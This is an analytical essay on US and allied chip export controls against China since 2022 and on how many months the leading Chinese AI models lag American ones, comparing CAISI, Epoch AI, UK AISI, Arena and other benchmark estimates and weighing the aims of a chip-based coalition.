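# What Chinese AI models trained under chip restrictions show about leaving China out of an AI coalition

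## What has China been denied, and what would a coalition without it be for?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some of its partners, including the Netherlands and Japan, have adopted their own controls. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), have nonetheless kept releasing models, which trail the best American ones by some months in their scores.

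A handful of states control the supply of advanced chips, and a small group of them could use that control to set terms for how the world develops AI, with China excluded. Whether this could work depends on how a chip shortage affects a country's AI, and China since 2022 is the largest test so far. Here, "the frontier" means the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. "The lag" means the number of months between a leading American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.

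### Why a leading model takes thousands of chips

A large language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To set their values during training, the developer's computers feed the model a piece of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of word-pieces. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb is six per parameter per word-piece. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion word-pieces therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

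Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. One such chip would need some 7,000 years for the job. Twenty-five thousand of them, working together, would need about three and a half months. (These are round numbers for illustration; models and methods differ.)

The chips have to work together because no single chip can hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model in this example takes up a terabyte, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times the model's size for intermediate results. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which exchange partial results at every step. So three properties of a chip matter: how fast it calculates, how fast it gets data from its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other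 chips. For the memory, chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. American rules have targeted each of these three properties at various times, which explains much of the rules' complicated history.

Developers use chips for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training builds a model's basic abilities from large amounts of data and takes substantial computing power, as the American broadcaster VOA explains in a report on Chinese developers. Post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, often depends more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic, so a chip that is poor for pre-training can still be good for inference.

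### Who makes the chips

Most leading models train and run on Nvidia's chips, as The Straits Times noted in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The two generations that matter most here are Hopper, which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, and its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia, an American company, designs these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, as it does for most of Nvidia's rivals. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

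The tightest bottleneck is earlier in the supply chain, in lithography, where a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on the risks of AI, the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, three years before the chip controls. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment in a chip factory, and American firms dominate chip design software. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips and depends on Chinese factories that don't have ASML's best machines.

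### The restrictions, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American controls on exports of this kind. It usually requires a licence rather than forbidding a sale outright, and it states how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the seller should expect a refusal.

The first rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It also limited the help that American citizens and companies could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The rule restricted a chip only if its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips both passed a threshold, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which kept the H100's processing performance but had less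 than half its link speed. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had designed its 800-series chips for the Chinese market.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed from the test in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), so processing performance alone could make a chip subject to the controls. BIS measures this as total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, and an H100 or H800 scores almost 16,000. BIS added a second threshold, for performance per area of silicon, to stop sellers getting round the first with a batch of smaller chips. The same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 in a stock-exchange filing among the products that would need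 a licence. The rule allowed about thirty days' grace, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Chinese firms therefore had at most about a year to buy H800s legally.

The 2023 rule also reached beyond China's borders. It required a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters in China. It did not expressly settle whether a Chinese company could rent time on such chips in somebody else's data centre, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries grew to meet that demand. BIS addressed overseas rental only in November 2026. (A broader scheme of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, would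 have sorted importing countries into three tiers, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed at the time. BIS never enforced it.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended export controls to certain high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. This was aimed less at Nvidia's customers than at Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, who need the memory for their own chips.

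Nvidia had meanwhile built another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, which kept it under the 2023 threshold, but it has faster memory than the H100 and fast connections. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it in China. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that concern about the H20's fast connections led to the decision. In July Nvidia said it had assurances of licences, and in August the government began granting them, expecting 15% of the revenue in return. The government published neither decision as a rule, so the dates come from Nvidia's disclosures.

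On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by allowing case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits, but a Blackwell B200, at about 36,000 TPP, exceeds the first. The seller must show that American customers will suffer no delay, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. But The Straits Times reported in April 2026 that disagreements in both countries over the terms had held up shipments.

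| Date | Step | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools; the chip limits took effect on 21 October | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds that ban the H800 and A800; in force for these chips from 23 October | Bureau of Industry and Security; Export Compliance Daily |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, with compliance due from 31 December | Bureau of Industry and Security |
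| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20; on 14 April the government told Nvidia that it would last indefinitely | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | Reversal: assurance of H20 licences in July, first licences in August | Nvidia's public statements; no published rule |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents, with conditions | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls extended to large-scale overseas rental | VOA |

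Over these four years the controls tightened in some ways and loosened in others. China lost access to the H800 and imported memory, lost and regained access to the H20, and gained conditional access to a chip better than any it could legally buy in 2023. It could not legally buy Blackwell chips at any point in this period, but the rules did not clearly bar it from renting them until late 2026.

### Chokepoints, and a coalition built on them

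*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is a standard account in political science of how a state can turn its place in a supply chain into power over others. Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks come to run through a few hubs, because new participants connect to whoever already has the most connections or experience and because large firms have lower costs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the states where they are located can then use them to put pressure on other states.

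Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control of a network hub. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example of a hub that allows both is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it struggles to do international business. For chips, a chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off.

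Under the theory, a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical authority over it and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to shut other states out. A good with many suppliers doesn't give a state this kind of power. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

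The chip supply chain meets these conditions unusually well, though only partly because of its geography. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers are all based outside the United States. Washington has brought them under its controls partly through diplomacy and partly through its foreign direct product rules, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the claim is broad. But it depends on other governments tolerating it and on American tools remaining hard to replace.

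A chokepoint coalition is a small group of states that uses joint control of chip supply to set terms for advanced AI. Its natural members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Today's export controls resemble the work of such a coalition, but the United States writes most of the rules, changes them alone and has not tied them to any common terms for AI.

Farrell and Newman hold that networks resist change over the short to medium term but may shift in the longer run. In one of their historical cases, Britain had a near monopoly of the infrastructure for international communications before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Being cut off gives a state a new reason to build around the hub. How fast it can do so has to be learned from evidence, because the theory does not cover it.

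### Denial and delay

Denial keeps a state from ever reaching a capability, while delay makes it get there later. An exporter can deny a chip completely and still only delay what the chip would have been used for, so the two are easy to confuse. American statements about the controls contain both ideas. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of controls sufficient "to prevent the PRC's possession of sensitive items". *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, described the same package as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* that the United States "can slow, but not stop" China's advance.

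A little arithmetic shows what would separate them. Suppose that a capability today takes R times as much training compute as the excluded state can muster. Better methods shrink the requirement by a factor k each year, and the state's own supply of compute grows by a factor g each year. It then reaches the capability after

t = ln R / ln (k × g) years.

If a state has a tenth of what it needs, the requirement halves every year and its supply grows by half, then k × g is 3 and the wait is about two years. The state never arrives only if k × g is 1 or less, meaning its supply shrinks at least as fast as methods improve. The formula leaves out much, including copying from stronger models, but it shows why denial is much harder than delay.

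It applies to a fixed capability. Because the frontier keeps moving, a state could stay behind it permanently and still reach every past frontier level some time later. That lasting delay would be enough for some purposes.

The lag also doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers might have trailed American ones anyway, either because they lacked money or because they started later. The delay the controls cause is the actual lag minus the lag that would have existed without them, and nobody can observe the second figure directly.

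### Four aims

The most ambitious aim would be to deny outsiders a capability altogether. A coalition might decide that no outsider should ever have AI that lets non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or that supports powerful cyberattacks, two of the dangers BIS named when it restricted memory. The evidence would have to show that the capability needs a large number of advanced chips, that it will go on needing them, and that Chinese factories won't supply a substitute. It would also have to show that every other route can be kept shut, because a single open one would defeat the aim. Those routes include smuggling chips, renting them overseas, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and downloading an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run).

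A coalition could aim only to gain time for defensive work. If a new model can find software flaws much faster than people can, a lead of a few months lets members repair their most important systems before a rival has a similar model. 80,000 Hours gives the current example of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns and expects a Chinese model to match it within months. A coalition with this aim could succeed even if China eventually caught up. Its success would depend on how far China lags in the dangerous capability itself, which may differ from its lag on general tests, how much of that lag the controls cause, and how long the defensive work takes. Members would also have to use the time for defence, and a six-month lead would be of little use for repairs that take two years.

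A third possible aim is to keep outsiders from overtaking during a joint slowdown. Some people want the leading developers to slow down until they understand their systems better, and the usual reply is that China would then pass them. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, who put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. Suppose the coalition leads by L months and slows to a fraction s of its former pace, while the outsider continues at the pace both had before. The outsider catches up after L / (1 − s) months. If the lead is six months, the outsider catches up in six months if the coalition stops completely and in twelve if it slows to half speed.

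That calculation assumes that the outsider keeps its pace. A developer that relies on copying the leaders would slow down when they do, and one short of chips might be unable to go further without help, but one with good methods of its own and enough compute would carry on. Measuring the lag while everyone is running at full speed cannot distinguish these cases. The evidence would have to show what drives Chinese progress, and whether tighter chip controls could keep it below the coalition's reduced pace for as long as the slowdown lasts. BIS has already stated a similar but more modest aim for the conditions on the H200, which are meant, among other things, to keep the buying country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

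Finally, the coalition could want bargaining power over the excluded state. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a position in a network that an actor can exploit "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". The members would offer chips, or threaten to withhold them, in return for something they want from Beijing, such as inspections of data centres or agreed limits on training. The evidence would have to show that the Chinese government values the chips enough to make such concessions. Demand from Chinese companies does not prove this, since 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington approved the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. The coalition would also need to stay united while it bargained, and China would need to believe that supply, once restored, would continue.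 The American reversals of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on any of these points, because the published conditions bind sellers and buyers and place no requirements on the Chinese government's conduct in AI. A coalition committed to permanent denial could not bargain in this way, since it could never offer to sell.

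## How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six weeks to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because every major release changes the gap. But estimates for the same model also differ by months, depending on which tests the evaluator ran and how it converted the scores into a time lag.

### From scores to months

Evaluators measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. They calculate a Chinese model's lag by finding the first American model that scored as well and comparing the two release dates.

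Two models almost never have the same score, so the lag between them has to be estimated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi's level sometime between those two releases, which puts the lag at five to eight and a half months. If progress between the two was steady, the lag is about seven months.

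Another method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because it doesn't depend on which model is the nearest neighbour, but concedes that it hides sudden breaks in a trend.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers about nine months of progress. The gap between two models is probably more certain than either score, because the scores share much of the same error, but a difference of a month or two between published lags still means little.

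All these figures measure the time since the frontier was at the Chinese model's current level. A coalition that wants time for defensive work needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time until a Chinese model reaches today's frontier. That requires a forecast, and almost nobody publishes one. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, about five months behind on Epoch's scale. But the same analysis projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

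### How CAISI calculates ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It has published the most detailed series of measurements of Chinese models, using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. The models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks that of the exam questions. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

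p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model with ability θ has odds of success p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ) on a task of difficulty δ, so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). CAISI can therefore place models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then expresses ability in points, much like chess ratings, so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task.

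DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, came out at 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. GPT-5.5 therefore has about twelve times V4's odds on any given task. (Each score has a margin of 28 points, which would allow for anything from ten to sixteen times.)

If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are twelve times V4's, the gap in their success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 solves a kind of task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, but if V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. A benchmark of easy tasks will therefore make the two models look almost equal, even when a harder benchmark would show a wide gap.

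Comparing V4 with GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, shows how far V4 is behind the frontier in ability. To measure the gap in time, CAISI looked for an American model similar in ability to V4 and found GPT-5, which came out about eight months before V4.

The formula uses a single number for ability, as if a better model were better at everything by the same factor. The table shows that V4's results are much less even, compared with those of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

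| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
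| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 matches or nearly matches the American models in science and mathematics. Nearly all of its deficit comes from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles.

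### The measurements since September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, announced that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores are less lopsided than Lutnick's statement suggests. According to a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

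The table comes from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40% on Cybench, the same as V3.1. CAISI did not estimate a lag in months from either evaluation.

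According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 until the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months, which is close to that average. Later that month, Epoch AI reported a shorter lag: since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Closed models are available only through the developer's service. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so evaluators often use this comparison as a stand-in for one between countries. Epoch's two figures are hard to reconcile, since at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lag measured in months depends heavily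 on which release the open model has just matched. Kimi K2.6's lag of at least five months also suggests that four is towards the low end.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so measured by release dates it was about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber.

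The drop in the measured lag from eight months to six doesn't show that the lag shrank in the spring, because the two measurements don't cover the same abilities. The results that CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas. On PortBench, the one test cited here for both models, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 44%, a difference within the margins of error.

That month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own estimate for cyber, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Its tests included separate cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance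 from just four months ago* explains. Both government bodies put GLM-5.2 roughly four months or somewhat more behind in cyber, but they work together and share methods, so their results aren't fully independent. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general estimate of four to eight months, though the institute took that figure from outside data.

Epoch AI's most recent estimate is also for cyber capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of UK AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

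### Kimi K3 and simulated attacks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model to date. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The evaluators first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model must build an exploit, a program that attacks through the flaw, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The early stages involve crashing the browser. At the last stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

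Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the final stage, Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

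An American model first completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attacks. The first Chinese success on "The Last Ones" came about three months after the first American one. If the standard were success in most attempts, Kimi K3 had not met it, and China had not yet caught up. No Chinese model had completed the last stage of ExploitBench, so the lag there could not be measured.

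The lag therefore depends on the task and on how reliably the model has to do it. For some dangers one success is enough, as when a criminal can run an attack ten times and needs it to work only once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. They also warned that the simulated network used for testing has no active defenders, doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a path to the goal.

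The joint test was preliminary, and the evaluators could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities. Ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off and would have found the American models less helpful for an attack than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

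### Results that show near parity

On other measures published in the same months, China is almost level with the United States. Axios covered Kimi K3 under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*, relying mainly on Arena, a website where people give two anonymous models the same request and vote for the better answer. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there at building the visible part of websites. In Arena's general text ranking, it was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Kimi K3 also came third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

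Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported in April. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 3% behind, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but only three of the fifteen highest-ranked models on LiveBench were Chinese.

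Chinese developers' own results are just as favourable. According to CAISI, the results in DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro would make the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would mean a lag of about two months instead of eight. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

### Why the measures disagree

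Converting a percentage gap into a time lag requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise. A deficit of 2.3 points on LiveBench could represent many months if the best American score has barely moved in half a year, but only weeks if that score rises by several points a month. The 2.7% and 3% figures don't measure that rate, so neither contradicts a lag of six or eight months.

The choice of tests matters more. Without hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, the table of V4's results has six tests. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of them and is within five points of it on the other two. Anyone who saw only those six would agree with DeepSeek. In CAISI's own comparison, too, V4 looks about level with the leaders on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report and falls behind on others.

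CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results. This matters because CAISI is an agency of a government that wants to show American superiority, so it could be suspected of picking tests on which the Chinese model would do badly. It ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used a special mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

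The reply answers the charge of picking tests after the fact, but the suite may still have been an unfair mixture to begin with. Hacking and abstract reasoning each count as a full domain but have only one benchmark each among the nine, so on those nine tests alone, the three on which V4 does worst carry half the weight. Somebody who cared mainly about science and mathematics could defend a different weighting and would find a much smaller lag. PortBench is also unpublished, so outsiders can't check it. The best reason to trust CAISI's figure is that Epoch AI, which has no such stake and weights its tests differently, found an average lag of seven months over three years.

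CAISI keeps PortBench private because a public benchmark's tasks can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train on very similar ones, and the score then overstates what the model can do with unfamiliar work. V4 is five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and sixteen points behind on PortBench. Such training could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but the pattern isn't peculiar to Chinese models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI also tested, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4. The public test may simply be too easy now to separate strong models from middling ones.

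According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a mild form of training towards benchmarks is standard across the industry, not just in China, and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. In the newsletter's view, Z.ai's published scores are genuine, but GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals. Distillation from those rivals could also produce this narrowness.

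A model with narrow strengths does well if the evaluator tests those strengths. scaling01 points out that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 tested work with images or agents (models that carry out a task in many steps with tools), and that none covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. Agent tasks and short programming tasks also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier, or about three months by trend lines. On Epoch's scale, it was four and a half to five and a half months behind, or six by trend lines, though scaling01 had to estimate its score from early results. The difference between the two indexes is larger than any change in the lag that evaluators have measured during 2026.

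This doesn't make the shorter figure wrong. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a decent measure of everyday usefulness, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. By contrast, it says, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the sensation of January 2025, for valuable work. A company choosing a programming assistant can reasonably conclude that the gap is small. But a chokepoint coalition is concerned with dangerous capabilities, and judging by the joint cyber test, the gap there was larger.

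Arena's votes, by contrast, measure whether people like an answer, and many models give a good answer to an ordinary request. In late November 2026, the leading model on Arena's text board had 1527 points and the best Chinese model had 1488. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. The two models' answers may well be about equally good, but votes on everyday requests can't show which model would complete a 32-step attack.

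Finally, evaluators limit how many tokens, or word-pieces, a model may read and write during a task. CAISI allowed half a million tokens for each task in SWE-Bench Verified and a million in PortBench, counting the model's output in full and the text it reads at much less. "The Last Ones" had a limit of 100 million. Chinese models tend to use more tokens for the same reasoning, in scaling01's judgement, so a common limit holds them back more. They are also cheaper. Axios put Kimi K3's price at 40% below that of Opus 4.8. A limit in dollars would therefore disadvantage them less than a limit in tokens, and an attacker with a budget is limited in dollars. How much this would change the results is unknown, because neither institute has published the same tests under both kinds of limit.

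### The standings in late 2026

By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times. That month Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, still estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cited that estimate and suggested that the gap might since have grown to as much as nine months. The article gives reasons for a longer lag but no calculation, so the nine-month figure is a guess.

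The table shows where the newest Chinese models stood. The Arena results are for the week of 16 to 22 November and come from ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site. The Artificial Analysis scores come from Tom's Hardware, which reported them a few days later.

| Ranking | Leading model | Chinese models (position) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Google Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 (22nd); Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1482 (29th); GLM-5.3, 1482 (30th) |
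| Arena, website front ends | Claude Fable 5.2, 1824 | Qwen4-Max, 1751 (9th); Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1683 (17th); Kimi K3, 1659 (22nd) |
| Arena, agents | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | Qwen4-Max, 7.3% (18th); Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3.9% (24th) |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |

Kimi K3 led the front-end board in July but had fallen to 22nd four months later. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max did better. The oldest American model above Qwen4-Max was GPT-6 Astra, from September, and its lead was within the margin of error, which suggests a lag of two or three months for front-end work. The text board has probably stopped measuring progress at the top, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was level with several of the company's newer and stronger models. No Chinese model had yet reached Opus 4.6's score there, but that is probably not good evidence of a lag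 of more than nine months.

The 18-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and the gap on the agent board are harder to dismiss. According to Tom's Hardware, part of the index gap comes from a change of method that autumn, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The difference between the July and November gaps therefore doesn't measure how much further Chinese models fell behind. The November gap also reflects a single week, shortly after several American releases, and does not by itself show whether the lag is growing.

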